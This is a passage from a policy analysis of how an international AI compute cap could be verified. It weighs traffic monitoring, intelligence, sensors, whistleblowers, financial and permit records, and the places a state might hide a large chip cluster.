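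Traffic limits are more practical at declared sites, where they could stop an owner from secretly adding known chips to a hidden run. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the outside connection of a group of, say, 128 chips so that the group can send text answers but not training updates. If each chip produces 1,000 four-byte tokens a second, the group needs only about 0.004 Gbit/s. Even the low-communication run in the table needs 20 times that. The margin would be smaller if the site also handled images or long documents.

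### Who could watch the traffic

Network operators routinely measure traffic to bill customers and plan capacity. A government looking for a private company's cluster on its own territory could order them to search these records. The search could start with buildings that use a lot of electricity for no obvious reason, because looking for 0.08 Gbit/s flows across a whole country would turn up far too many businesses.

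If the operator rents its chips from a cloud provider, the provider can see more, because it also runs the network inside the data center. It might notice a training run that spans several regions, since cloud scheduling software usually keeps each job in one region. But the provider already knows where those chips are, so this is closer to monitoring declared chips than to finding hidden ones.

A foreign state is much harder to watch. If all its sites are on its own territory, the updates between them travel over domestic cables, and an intelligence service that taps only international cables would miss them. The service would need a tap inside the country or secret access to an operator's equipment. Even then, it would have to know which of many thousands of connections to examine. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the smallest cluster that signals intelligence could detect, and there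 seems to be no published field test in which anyone identified a hidden training run from its external traffic.

### Messages about the cluster

Signals intelligence also includes people's messages, which may reveal more than the training traffic. One readable message about replacing failed AI chips could be enough to justify an inspection, whereas encrypted data is ambiguous however accurately someone measures it. The owner can keep the chips' traffic inside the building but still has to communicate with suppliers, contractors and job applicants outside it.

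Messages about faults are a promising target for monitoring because training runs have so many faults. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which overheated or overloaded hardware slowed training by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Operators have to diagnose these problems and order parts, and they may need help from the manufacturer. Messages about purchases could reveal the number of chips and the delivery address, and messages about staffing could show that a supposed warehouse is hiring people who know how to run a large cluster.

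An intelligence service still has to find the right messages. Scher and Thiergart suggest concentrating on AI developers, data centers and chip producers. That would work best against a project that recruits from known companies or buys from known suppliers. Many people encrypt their messages, so the service might have to break into a phone or computer to read them. Even if it learns only who contacted whom, that could reveal a link between a chip reseller and an otherwise unremarkable building.

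Baker and colleagues point out that intelligence services can do this without the other side's cooperation, but consider its effectiveness unclear. A violator could limit the project to a small, well-vetted group and watch them closely. AI could also take over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people to exchange messages. The nuclear precedent is somewhat encouraging, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

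### Sound, vibration and electromagnetic leakage

A running cluster also makes noise, shakes the ground slightly and gives off electromagnetic fields. Intelligence agencies call the study of such traces measurement and signature intelligence, or MASINT. *MASINT* (2022), a short introduction to the field by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, distinguishes it from signals intelligence by how analysts use the energy they collect. In signals intelligence, for example, they recover communications from a radio signal, while in MASINT they use the signal to work out what kind of equipment produced it.

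Two branches of MASINT are relevant to AI clusters. Geophysical sensors measure vibrations, pressure waves and magnetic fields, and can reveal underground facilities, among other things, according to ODNI's primer. Radio-frequency sensors can pick up unintended emissions from electronic and mechanical equipment. The primer doesn't mention data centers or give the range of these sensors.

The best public figures on range are old. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, studied how to find out what goes on inside underground facilities. Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999), in *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, give these ranges:

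| Method | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Geophones (sensitive vibration sensors in the ground) | Presence and position of machines | Up to 1 km |
| Sensors near a power line | Current and voltage of the equipment | About 100 m |
| Passive electromagnetic sensors | Position of electrical machines | About 1 km, with an uncertain outlook |

A geophone's range depends on the ground and the frequency. At the highest frequencies Happer and colleagues considered useful, it has to be within 200–600 meters of the machine in solid rock and within 20–60 meters in soil. A laser can measure vibrations from farther away, but the group considered ordinary laser systems impractical for reading ground vibrations beyond a fraction of a kilometer. Sound also fades quickly in air. Fans that produce 70 decibels at 10 meters would produce about 30 at a kilometer, roughly as loud as a quiet bedroom.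 Sound travels much farther in water, but this matters only for a cluster hidden at sea.

Electromagnetic leakage weakens quickly with distance. Far from a machine, its magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, so it is a thousand times weaker at 1 km than at 100 meters. Commercial sensors could in principle detect very weak fields at a kilometer, but lightning and disturbances in the upper atmosphere produce noise at the same frequencies. The owner can also shield the equipment.

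Even a clear vibration signal would be ambiguous, because most of a data center's vibration comes from fans, pumps and chillers, which hospitals and factories also have. Happer and colleagues say that detecting an exhaust fan is of little value in itself, though locating it may show where the air ducts are. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from anything else underground.

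The power line is the most promising place for a sensor because its current rises and falls directly with the chips' work. Happer and colleagues describe small, inconspicuous devices that someone could attach to a line and read remotely. Without the utility's help, a modern version could probably take the two readings a second that Kimpson and colleagues needed in their simulations. This approach probably wouldn't work if the owner had smoothed the load with batteries.

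All these sensors are much better at checking a suspected site than at finding one, and Koopmanschap and Barten classify geophysical sensing as a tool for confirmation only. The ranges above support that classification. A geophone with a range of 1 km covers about 3 square kilometers, so covering China once would take roughly 3 million of them, and each would also pick up other fans and pumps nearby. A handful of sensors around one suspicious warehouse could show whether heavy cooling equipment was running and roughly where it stood, but someone would have to place them there, which is risky in a hostile country.

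There seems to be no public field test of any of these methods on an AI cluster. The closest tests that Happer and colleagues describe used lasers to measure vibrations from an exhaust stack above underground generators and from a 1 MW tunnel-boring machine about 50 meters down. The researchers expected ordinary machinery in an underground facility to produce much weaker signals at the surface than the boring machine. Intelligence agencies may have secretly done better tests since then.

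The search for North Korean tunnels shows how hard it is to use such sensors without a tip. Hundreds of American and South Korean personnel searched along the border with drills, seismic sensors and aerial photographs. They found four tunnels between 1974 and 1990, although defectors said North Korea had completed about a dozen by the 1970s. Happer and colleagues attribute the finds mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. The sensors mostly helped pinpoint tunnels that searchers had already heard about. An AI cluster might be easier to detect than a finished tunnel because its cooling runs day and night, but the tunnel searchers had only a narrow strip of land to search and free access to their own side of it.

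## What would insiders, payments and public records reveal?

Defectors did more than sensors to reveal the North Korean tunnels, and a large AI cluster also involves many people who could reveal it. Construction workers build the hall, electricians connect it, technicians replace failed parts, and researchers run the training. Others learn about the site without visiting it. Baker and colleagues list staff at companies that supply chips, energy and other equipment, as well as people in finance, purchasing and legal departments.

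### How many people would know?

Most builders leave before training starts, but the owner needs technicians throughout because hardware keeps failing. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a 10,000-chip cluster would have about five interruptions a day and a 100,000-chip cluster about 47.

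Software can restart a run without help, and Meta said that only three interruptions needed significant manual work. But a 10,000-chip cluster would have about 370 hardware faults over 100 days, so someone would have to replace parts or the owner would need a large stock of spare servers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) identifies this hands-on work as the main obstacle to training on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. At the same rate, a 290-chip cluster would have about 11 faults in 100 days, which one trusted technician could handle.

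Companies publish job figures mostly for sites much larger than a 100,000-chip cluster, which would draw about 140 MW. Meta expects about 100 permanent jobs and more than 1,800 construction workers at peak for a data center in El Paso, Texas, that could grow to 1 GW. For a site of over 2 GW in Richland Parish, Louisiana, it announced 500 permanent jobs and 5,000 construction workers. Scaled down by power capacity, these figures imply 14 to 35 permanent staff and 250 to 350 construction workers for the 140 MW site.

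Scaling down further gives only two or three permanent staff for 10,000 chips, which is too few. Keeping one position filled around the clock takes about five people, so having two technicians and a guard on every shift requires about 15.

The number of researchers is harder to estimate. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret project could leave out everyone who works on products, and GPT-4 had only 85 "core contributors". The table combines these figures into rough estimates, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

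| Group | 10,000 chips (14 MW) | 100,000 chips (140 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and electricians at the busiest time | 50–100 | 250–400 |
| Permanent site staff | 15–25 | 30–60 |
| Researchers and engineers | 50–150 | 100–300 |
| Total, without suppliers and officials | about 100–300 | about 400–800 |

Many of these people wouldn't know they were helping to break an agreement. An electrician may think the building is an ordinary data center. An owner who moves chips into an existing hall also needs few builders. But if the compute cap were well publicized, a technician who handled thousands of AI chips and never saw an inspector would have good reason to be suspicious.

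Baker and colleagues expect that projects would still need people to lead them and to build and maintain data centers, even if AI systems take over much of the research. In that case, technicians and suppliers would become more important sources than researchers.

### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protection for whistleblowers. The usual model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010 (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). The SEC also lets them stay anonymous and protects them from retaliation.

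Whistleblower rewards can be large enough to change someone's life. Three whistleblowers exposed the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million in 2016, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

A compute cap could support similar rewards. At about $31,000 per chip, a reward of 10–30% of the chips' price would be $31–93 million for 10,000 H100s and about $1–3 million for 290. A government that seized a private company's chips could sell them to a monitored data center and pay the reward from the proceeds. It couldn't seize a foreign state's chips, so other governments would have to fund rewards for reporting those. Large rewards also attract false accusations, and Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators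 can confirm a report independently.

Most people the SEC deals with can phone a lawyer, but someone inside a secret cluster may work under cameras and on a computer the employer monitors. Encrypted messaging does little against either. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that employers regularly send staff to an office the inspectors control. All visits would last the same time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of the conversation.

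This arrangement works much better for declared companies than for undeclared clusters, because a state hiding a cluster would not send the people who worked there. The office could still hear from people less directly involved in the project, such as a chip distributor's accountant or an engineer whose colleagues had suddenly left for jobs they wouldn't discuss.

### Where informers go to prison

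A state can also frighten insiders into silence by taking away their passports, watching their families and housing them on a guarded site. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but this helps only those who can get out or pass on a message before they leave.

The effect of fear is easier to see with numbers. If each person who knows about a cluster has the same independent chance of reporting it, then:

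chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people)

| People who know | Chance of a report at 1% per person | Chance of a report at 0.1% per person |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 45% |

Nobody knows the real chance that any one person would inform, and people in a vetted group don't decide independently. Still, the table suggests that threats and careful selection could cancel out the advantage of having hundreds of potential informers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to implement but similarly find their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

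Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that states would sign a strict agreement only if people were widely worried about AI, and that some insiders would then be worried too. This seems right for a company in an open society. But a government choosing staff for a secret project would look for people who weren't worried about AI, or who feared a foreign rival more.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) makes the strongest claim. It considers a training run split across tens of thousands of small sites, each visited by technicians, and says an evader couldn't possibly guarantee that no technician would talk. That is true, but an evader may not need a guarantee, and a technician who saw only one small rack might have little to report.

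Insiders may also come forward too late. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons program only after it had run for many years, but a training run can finish in 100 days. The months spent building the cluster beforehand give insiders more time to speak, if they know what they are building.

Defectors can also lie. A defector known as Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the US government used it in its case for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Claims about an AI cluster should be easier to check, since a real informer can give an address, but inspectors need permission to go there. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand short-notice inspections of any facility in another member state, with no right of refusal, as Scher points out, but no country has ever done so.

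### Interviews and missing researchers

Someone who does not intend to report a violation may still reveal it in an interview. Inspectors could ask a cooling engineer which sites she worked on last year and compare her answers with her employer's records and her colleagues' accounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview facility staff. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including spies and interviews, as highly feasible and available in under a year.

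Scher would fund research into better lie detectors for inspectors, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because governments could abuse the technology. Existing polygraphs wouldn't help much. The CIA and NSA require them for all staff, but scientists haven't established that they work for screening. If 50 of 10,000 researchers worked on a secret project, a test that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag 40 guilty people and about 500 innocent ones.

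A monitoring body could also track where leading researchers work. Only two of the eight proposals include this, both from MIRI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of relevant researchers. The body could ask each of them for a yearly statement of employment and look into unexplained absences. If thirty specialists in large training runs left their jobs within a few months and named no new employer, it would have good reason to ask questions.

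The group that matters most could be much smaller. *Article IX*, part of a commentary on a draft treaty, cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI research lab. Luan said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. A monitoring body could follow 150 people closely, but a state could also hide a team of that size.

Tracking famous researchers is less useful under a strict cap. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is smaller than the one behind DeepSeek-R1, and far more than 150 people now know how to carry out a run that size. A government could also keep its researchers on a university's payroll while they worked elsewhere. Scher therefore adds sting operations, in which investigators pose as chip buyers or as recruiters for a secret project. These could make private evaders afraid to approach anyone, but they would be much harder for an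 intelligence service to run inside a hostile state.

### Following the money

Chips cost about $9 million for a 290-chip cluster, about $310 million for a 10,000-chip cluster, and about $3.1 billion for a 100,000-chip cluster. Buildings, networking and power equipment cost extra. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the 10,000-chip cluster would add about $10 million a year.

Banks already have to report suspicious transactions. In the United States, they report them to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report led investigators to uncover an international bribery scheme, make several arrests and seize over $100 million. They propose that banks also flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and that governments compare these reports with customs data. Scher would use financial intelligence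 to look for chip rentals and hiring as well.

A payment of $310 million from an unknown company would probably attract attention. The cluster's owner could split the purchase among 31 shell companies, firms that exist mainly on paper, with each spending $10 million. Each payment would then look like a medium-sized company buying servers. A bank usually sees who paid whom, but may not know whether an invoice for "computer equipment" covers AI chips or ordinary office machines. Investigators would have to work out that all 31 companies had the same owner, or that their purchases went to the same building.

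Payments reveal even less when a state runs the project. A government can pay domestic suppliers through its own banks, where no foreign authority would see the transfers. Foreign investigators would have a chance of finding a payment only if the project bought something abroad. If the owner already has the chips, there would be no chip purchase to find.

### Permits, tenders and suppliers

Public records are useful because many of them identify a place or a buyer. A building permit, one of the sources for Epoch AI's map, gives an address. A tender (a public invitation to sell something to the government) identifies the buyer, and a job advertisement for AI hardware technicians includes a town.

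Tenders have also exposed diverted chips. In April 2024, Reuters reported that it had reviewed hundreds of Chinese tender documents and found ten Chinese buyers, including universities and research institutes, that had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers made by Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte. Reuters couldn't tell whether the sellers had bought the servers before the United States tightened its export rules. But anyone could have used the documents to identify buyers that American export controls were supposed to stop.

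The most detailed public count of Chinese AI data centers is in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider, a company that sells intelligence based on open sources, and SCSP, an American nonprofit concerned with technological competition. It lists 207 Chinese-owned sites, of which 106 were complete or operating and 101 had only been announced. Strider and SCSP don't say how many they found through tenders. An analyst at a consultancy linked to China's industry ministry gave a higher figure, more than 250 sites built or under construction by mid-2024.

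Their capacity figures add up to more than 750 exaFLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), but over half of that is at sites that had only been announced. The total also counts the full planned capacity of sites built in phases, and it mixes speeds measured at different levels of numerical precision because many sources don't state which they use.

Still, the 94 operating sites with a known capacity average about 3.7 exaFLOP/s, or 3,700 H100-equivalents. At the efficiencies given earlier for the H100 and for Huawei's Horinger site, a site of that size would draw roughly 5 to 8 MW. Open records can therefore reveal sites below the 10 MW at which satellites can reliably detect them, at least when the owners want attention.

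Strider searched for Chinese phrases meaning "intelligent computing center" and "supercomputing center" and included only publicly announced sites, so this method could not have found a cluster whose owner did not announce it. A government can exempt a secret site from permits, classify its tenders and recruit staff without advertising. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller sites leave fewer records even when nobody is hiding them.

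Suppliers' records are harder to avoid, because someone has to make the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest asking data center suppliers for private documents as well as reading their public statements. A manufacturer might remember sending ten chillers, enough for a 10 MW cluster, to a small warehouse. A 100 MW site also needs large transformers, which manufacturers build to order. But an owner could buy through a construction company or split the order among several suppliers, and an order for a 0.4 MW cluster would look like one for a supermarket.

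### Monitoring AI infrastructure like money laundering

Anti-money-laundering systems search for patterns across many records that each seem harmless. A similar system for AI would link company registrations and ownership, server imports, leases, building permits, grid connection requests, water use, job advertisements and satellite images. Suppose a new company leases a warehouse, requests 14 MW of power, orders ten chillers and looks for technicians who know AI servers. Each step has an ordinary explanation, but together they almost certainly indicate a data center. An analyst would then check whether its owner had declared it.

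Such a system would find data centers of all kinds, so most alarms would come from sites that run ordinary servers or belong to companies that had misunderstood the rules. In a cooperative country, inspectors could resolve these alarms with a visit. The number of alarms would depend mostly on the cap. Few companies would match the pattern at a cap of 10,000 chips, but at 290 chips the system would have to examine equipment purchases as small as $9 million. If AI chip sales in 2026 come to roughly $500 billion, they could include about 55,000 purchases of that size.

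The record of anti-money-laundering monitoring is also discouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. A search for clusters might do better, because seizing money is harder than noticing it and a cluster has to stay in one place while money can move. But shell companies defeat both kinds of monitoring by hiding the real buyer.

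Privacy is another objection, because the system would collect information about thousands of lawful businesses and their employees. Whoever ran it would learn a great deal about competitors' plans. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without firm limits could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. Limiting the system to large purchases would reduce this risk but miss the small clusters that satellites can't detect.

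Access to the records probably matters more than the software that links them. In the United States and Europe, authorities can obtain most of these records with a legal order, and journalists can read many without one. If a government were hiding its own cluster, the system would have only import data, foreign suppliers' records and whatever the government still published.

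## How well could a state hide a large cluster?

A government hiding a cluster on its own territory can withhold utility records, pay suppliers through its own banks, refuse overflights and keep inspectors out. It still has to house the chips, power them and get rid of the heat. Researchers have discussed four kinds of hiding place, each of which removes some traces but leaves others.

| Hiding place | Traces that fade | Traces that remain | When searchers have the best chance |
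|---|---|---|---|
| Factory or other heavy electricity user | New buildings, a new power line, an unexplained load | Extra cooling equipment, electricity use that doesn't fit the factory's output | While contractors refit the building |
| Underground | The building and the equipment on its roof | Excavated rock, outlets for heat, a power supply | During digging |
| Unreported hall in a declared data center | Almost everything visible from outside | Extra chips, floor space and power use | At any inspection inside |
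| Seabed | Nearly everything satellites can see of a running site | Ship traffic, cables to shore, a hum in the water | During construction and repairs |

A large cluster here means 100,000 H100s, which draw about 140 MW. A cluster of 10,000 draws about 14 MW.

### In a factory

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser study underwater sites but consider a site disguised as ordinary industry easier to hide. Equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments, workers can come and go without attracting attention, and there is little construction to see from above. A factory that already uses a lot of power also has a substation and high-voltage line.

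An aluminum smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year uses about 800 MW. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would raise the site's power use by about 18%, and a cluster of 10,000 by less than 2%. The owner could keep power use constant by making less aluminum, but the larger cluster would then reduce output by about 88,000 tonnes a year. Since a tonne of aluminum takes about two tonnes of alumina, a foreign analyst who counted alumina deliveries by ship or train might notice an 18% change, but a 2% change would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

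Cooling is harder to explain. 100,000 H100s would need about 140 large chillers, which a smelter has little use for because it releases much of its heat as hot air through roof vents. A chemical plant or power station is a better disguise because it may already have cooling towers. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide the difference in cooling fairly easily, but they are considering much smaller clusters of about 5,000 chips and 6 MW, each of which they think a state could probably hide if it had the chips.

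Heat is a better clue at a factory that has supposedly closed than at a working one, which would be hot anyway. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that analysts looking for secret nuclear plants can check for roofs where snow doesn't build up. Such a roof would be odd on a smelter that is supposed to be empty.

Moving into an existing building also leaves searchers less time. xAI put its first Colossus cluster into a former Electrolux factory in Memphis and says it had 100,000 chips running after 122 days. Huawei's Horinger site took 20 months from land clearing to operation. The most conspicuous equipment at the Memphis site was outdoors, including the gas turbines that photographs revealed. But xAI wasn't trying to hide the site, and a state hiding a cluster would presumably choose a factory that didn't need new turbines.

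From outside, then, 10,000 chips hidden in a factory that uses a lot of electricity would probably go unnoticed. With 100,000 chips, the cooling and electricity use would be slightly unusual for such a factory, but an analyst would have to examine that particular factory closely to notice.

### Underground

A state that digs a new underground hall has to dispose of the rock. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square meters, so 100,000 H100s would need about 20,000 square meters. With a 6-meter ceiling, a hall that size would require removing 120,000 cubic meters of solid rock, which swells to about 180,000 when broken up. Trucks would need roughly 15,000 trips to remove it, and a heap 10 meters high would cover about two hectares. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show a heap that size. Digging access tunnels and machine rooms would produce more rock.

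The heap of rock dug out for an underground cluster is suspicious only where nobody has another reason to dig. A big open-pit mine can move that much rock in a few days, and an old mine may already have enough space for the cluster. Teague and colleagues mention both putting a cluster in an existing mine and disguising the digging as mining or civil engineering. They also point out that technicians can repair chips much more easily underground than underwater.

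Heat is the most persistent trace because the surrounding rock can absorb very little of it. After 100 days, rock that started 20°C cooler than the air in the hall takes up only about 10 watts per square meter. Even 100,000 square meters of tunnel wall would absorb about 1 MW of the 140. The rest has to leave in air or water:

flow needed = heat ÷ (heat capacity per cubic meter × temperature rise)

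If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through the site, cooling requires nearly 7,800 cubic meters of air per second. At 10 meters per second, the outlets would need a total area of about 780 square meters, the size of three tennis courts. Water that warms by 10°C carries away the same heat at 3.3 cubic meters per second, the flow of a small river. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs a tenth as much air or water, and its airflow would be about what a large underground mine already uses.

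The cluster also needs a power line or its own generators. Scher and Thiergart note that some aircraft carriers have nuclear reactors with an electrical output in the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to generate the power covertly. But a reactor typically produces about three times as much heat as electricity, so a site that generated 140 MW this way would have to get rid of about 420 MW of heat.

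Military tunnels give some idea of how searchers find such places. Besides defectors and luck, visible traces can help. In 1974, a South Korean patrol found the first North Korean tunnel after noticing steam rising from the ground. Western intelligence reportedly discovered Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow before Iran declared it.

These cases are weak evidence of how often searches succeed, because the public record consists mostly of discovered tunnels and agencies rarely explain how they found them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider ground sensors especially useful for underground sites, where cameras can't see, but say the owner could defeat the sensors by damping the machines' vibrations.

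### In a declared data center

A declared data center already has the substation, cooling towers, technicians and chip deliveries that would look suspicious elsewhere. Its owner could report four halls to inspectors and secretly run a fifth. Satellite images would show nothing unusual, because the site is already known to be a data center.

Outside estimates of a large site's power are too rough to reveal a hidden hall. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment. A hidden hall with 100,000 H100s would use 13.5% of that, and one with 10,000 would use 1.4%. Epoch AI expects most of its power estimates to be within only a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Typical sites also use only 60–80% of their capacity, so a large site could power the hidden hall without any visible extension.

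A meter inside the site would be much more accurate. Inspectors calculate how much power the declared chips should use and compare it with the meter reading, a method Scher and Thiergart call power accounting. They warn that this is difficult when a site mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips and other processors, because the expected power use becomes uncertain. A 5% error at New Carlisle would be about 50 MW, enough to hide 10,000 extra H100s but not 100,000.

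Inspectors who can walk through the building have better options. Baker adapts several from nuclear inspections, as an illustration of what a system could look like:

- To find unreported chips in a declared server room, inspectors count the chips and check the identity numbers of some of them.
- To find chips in rooms that supposedly contain none, they look inside and leave cameras behind.
- To find a secret room, they compare the building with its plans, and use cameras, microphones and satellite images to detect later construction.
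- To stop the owner from moving chips around during a visit, they watch the exits and examine whatever leaves.

Random checks work well when the violation is large. If 5% of the chips in a server room were unreported, checking 45 chips at random would find at least one of them with 90% probability. Moving 100,000 H100s to avoid an inspection would be impractical, since they come in about 12,500 servers that weigh around 130 kg each. A hall for that many chips would be nearly the size of three football fields, so it would be hard to omit from a building plan that inspectors check on foot.

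The main difficulty for inspectors is getting into the building. Scher and Thiergart note that some data centers run a government's classified networks, so the government may refuse inspections for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. If an agreement exempted such sites, a state could hide a cluster in one. Inspectors might also skip ordinary data centers because they expect to find no AI chips there. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI, although that share must be lower now.

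This is probably the worst of the four places to hide a large cluster if inspectors have good access, because each visit gives them a new chance to find it, though it may be the best if they have no access.

### Under the sea

A few companies have put servers on the seabed, where seawater cools them. In Microsoft's Project Natick, a steel cylinder with 864 servers ran at a depth of about 36 meters off the Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020, drawing 240 kW. Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs a commercial site off Hainan with about 800 servers in two vessels. Highlander also has a 2.3 MW site near Shanghai, but it isn't completely submerged.

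Teague and colleagues (September 2026) assessed whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents about 35 meters underwater, and whether anyone would notice. They estimate that the cluster would draw 150–200 MW, 600 to 800 times as much as Natick, and assume it would consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Power and cooling seem feasible to them, since submarine cables already carry around a gigawatt.

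The heat would warm the water above the cluster slightly:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of a cubic meter of seawater × current speed × width of the cluster × depth over which the water mixes)

If 200 MW of heat enters a current 100 meters wide and mixes to a depth of 10 meters, the water warms by 0.3°C at a flow speed of 0.17 meters per second. Coastal currents are usually faster, so the change would usually be smaller. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3–0.5°C even in the calmer ocean basins, so Teague and colleagues conclude that a thermal satellite would probably miss the cluster. In a lake or sheltered inlet with little current, the water could warm by 0.7–2.4°C, which a satellite would be more likely to detect.

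Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but that plant has an output of about 5,900 MW and releases its heat at one point on the surface. SatVu's thermal camera is sharper, but it records a range of wavelengths unsuitable for measuring the sea's absolute temperature. Averaging many images of the same place might reveal a smaller temperature change, because the cluster stays put while natural variations partly cancel out. Tides would make this harder by moving the warm water back and forth.

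Sound is somewhat more promising. Transformers hum all day at 100 or 120 Hz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick up the cluster from about 5–20 km away. This figure is very rough, because their estimate of the loudness could be wrong by 15 decibels in either direction, and their basic calculation gives 3–60 km. The American network built to track Soviet submarines can detect sounds from much farther away, but it relies on a layer of deep water that carries sound well, and coastal water is too shallow to have that layer.

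A country's territorial sea extends 22 km from its coast, so the sensors would probably have to be inside it. China's mainland coast is about 14,500 km long. Watching all of it would take about 360 sensors with a range of 20 km, or 1,450 with a range of 5 km, even if the coast were a straight line. The listening buoys that navies drop from aircraft work for at most eight hours, so a permanent watch would need sensors fixed to the seabed.

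Hearing the hum also wouldn't prove that it came from a data center, because ships, wind farms and pumping stations make noise at the same frequencies. To confirm the source, searchers would probably have to send a small underwater vehicle with sonar, which the host country could detect. Teague and colleagues therefore think an agreement would have to permit such surveys explicitly. A state that refused to allow surveys or seabed microphones would attract suspicion.

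Searchers have a better chance of finding the cluster while a state is building it. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20–30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a site needs. Commercial ships carry transponders that report their position, and radar satellites can help find ships that have switched theirs off. The pods would probably come from a shipyard that can build pressure hulls, and Teague and colleagues assume there are 20–30 such yards worldwide. An order for 75 to 100 hulls would be unusual for any of them. But cable work that looks like an ordinary commercial job, such as connecting a wind farm, wouldn't stand out.

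Maintenance is the main obstacle for the owner of a seabed cluster. Technicians on land can reseat a loose connector within minutes, but nobody can open a sealed pod on the seabed. At the fault rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have about 3,700 hardware faults in 100 days. If each fault disabled an eight-chip server until someone raised the pod, about a quarter of the servers would be out of action by the end of that period. The owner would need either a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship, which would give searchers another opportunity to find the cluster.

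Natick's record suggests the problem could be smaller. Its servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable servers on land, probably because the cylinder contained dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to bump the equipment. At that rate, less than 4% of the servers would be out of action after 100 days, and the owner might not need to send a repair ship, so searchers can't count on seeing one. But Natick had no AI chips, and the nitrogen wouldn't prevent faults in the optical connections, which Teague and colleagues consider the worst reliability problem.

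Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could conceivably hide an underwater cluster completely. They think it would more likely be detected during construction or maintenance, if satellites were actively watching the cable ships and shipyards. They expect a state to prefer a disguised or underground site on land, which might be easier to find once built but is much easier to build unnoticed. That seems right, since an underwater cluster costs more, takes longer to build and depends on a few ships that anyone can follow.

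### Sites built before an agreement

A training site is easiest to see during digging, cable laying and refitting, which all happen before the first training run. A state that expects an agreement could finish this work before the agreement takes effect. Teague and colleagues make this point about submarine cables, and it applies at least as much to a factory that contractors refitted two years earlier. The state's chips would also be harder to detect if it bought them before anyone tracked sales.

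Old records can partly make up for this. Epoch AI used free Sentinel-2 images to work out when builders at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene cleared the land, started the buildings and finished the roofs. Even years later, analysts could search the same archive for unexplained construction, and they could also search old records of ship positions. But free images are too coarse to show chillers arriving at a factory, and sharp images exist only if someone ordered them at the time. Satellite archives also can't show what workers carried into a building.

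The search matters most when an agreement begins, and by then the owner may well have installed the chips. In that case, searchers would have to rely on signs a running site can't avoid, such as heat, electricity use and staff. Governments that wanted better evidence would have to start saving sharp images years before they agreed on a cap.

### Could 100,000 chips stay hidden?

Many researchers argue that the power supply, cooling and size of a cluster of 100,000 H100s make it impossible to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that hiding one would be difficult, but they say nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively hiding them.

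Those two judgments are compatible. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, hiding a cluster would be difficult, but a searcher who had found nothing still couldn't be sure that none existed. The difference matters more for policy. A one-in-ten chance of success may deter a state from trying, but it won't reassure a rival that needs near certainty before it gives up its own training runs.

Koopmanschap and Barten also expect satellites, aircraft and power monitoring to work partially against active concealment at 100,000 H100-equivalents and to fail at 10,000. Without concealment, they expect satellites and aircraft to work at both sizes, so in their assessment hiding raises the detectable size about tenfold. The four cases above fit this pattern fairly well. A factory or mine can plausibly account for 14 MW of extra electricity and heat, but a 140 MW load needs a much better explanation, though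 a few very large industrial sites could account for it.

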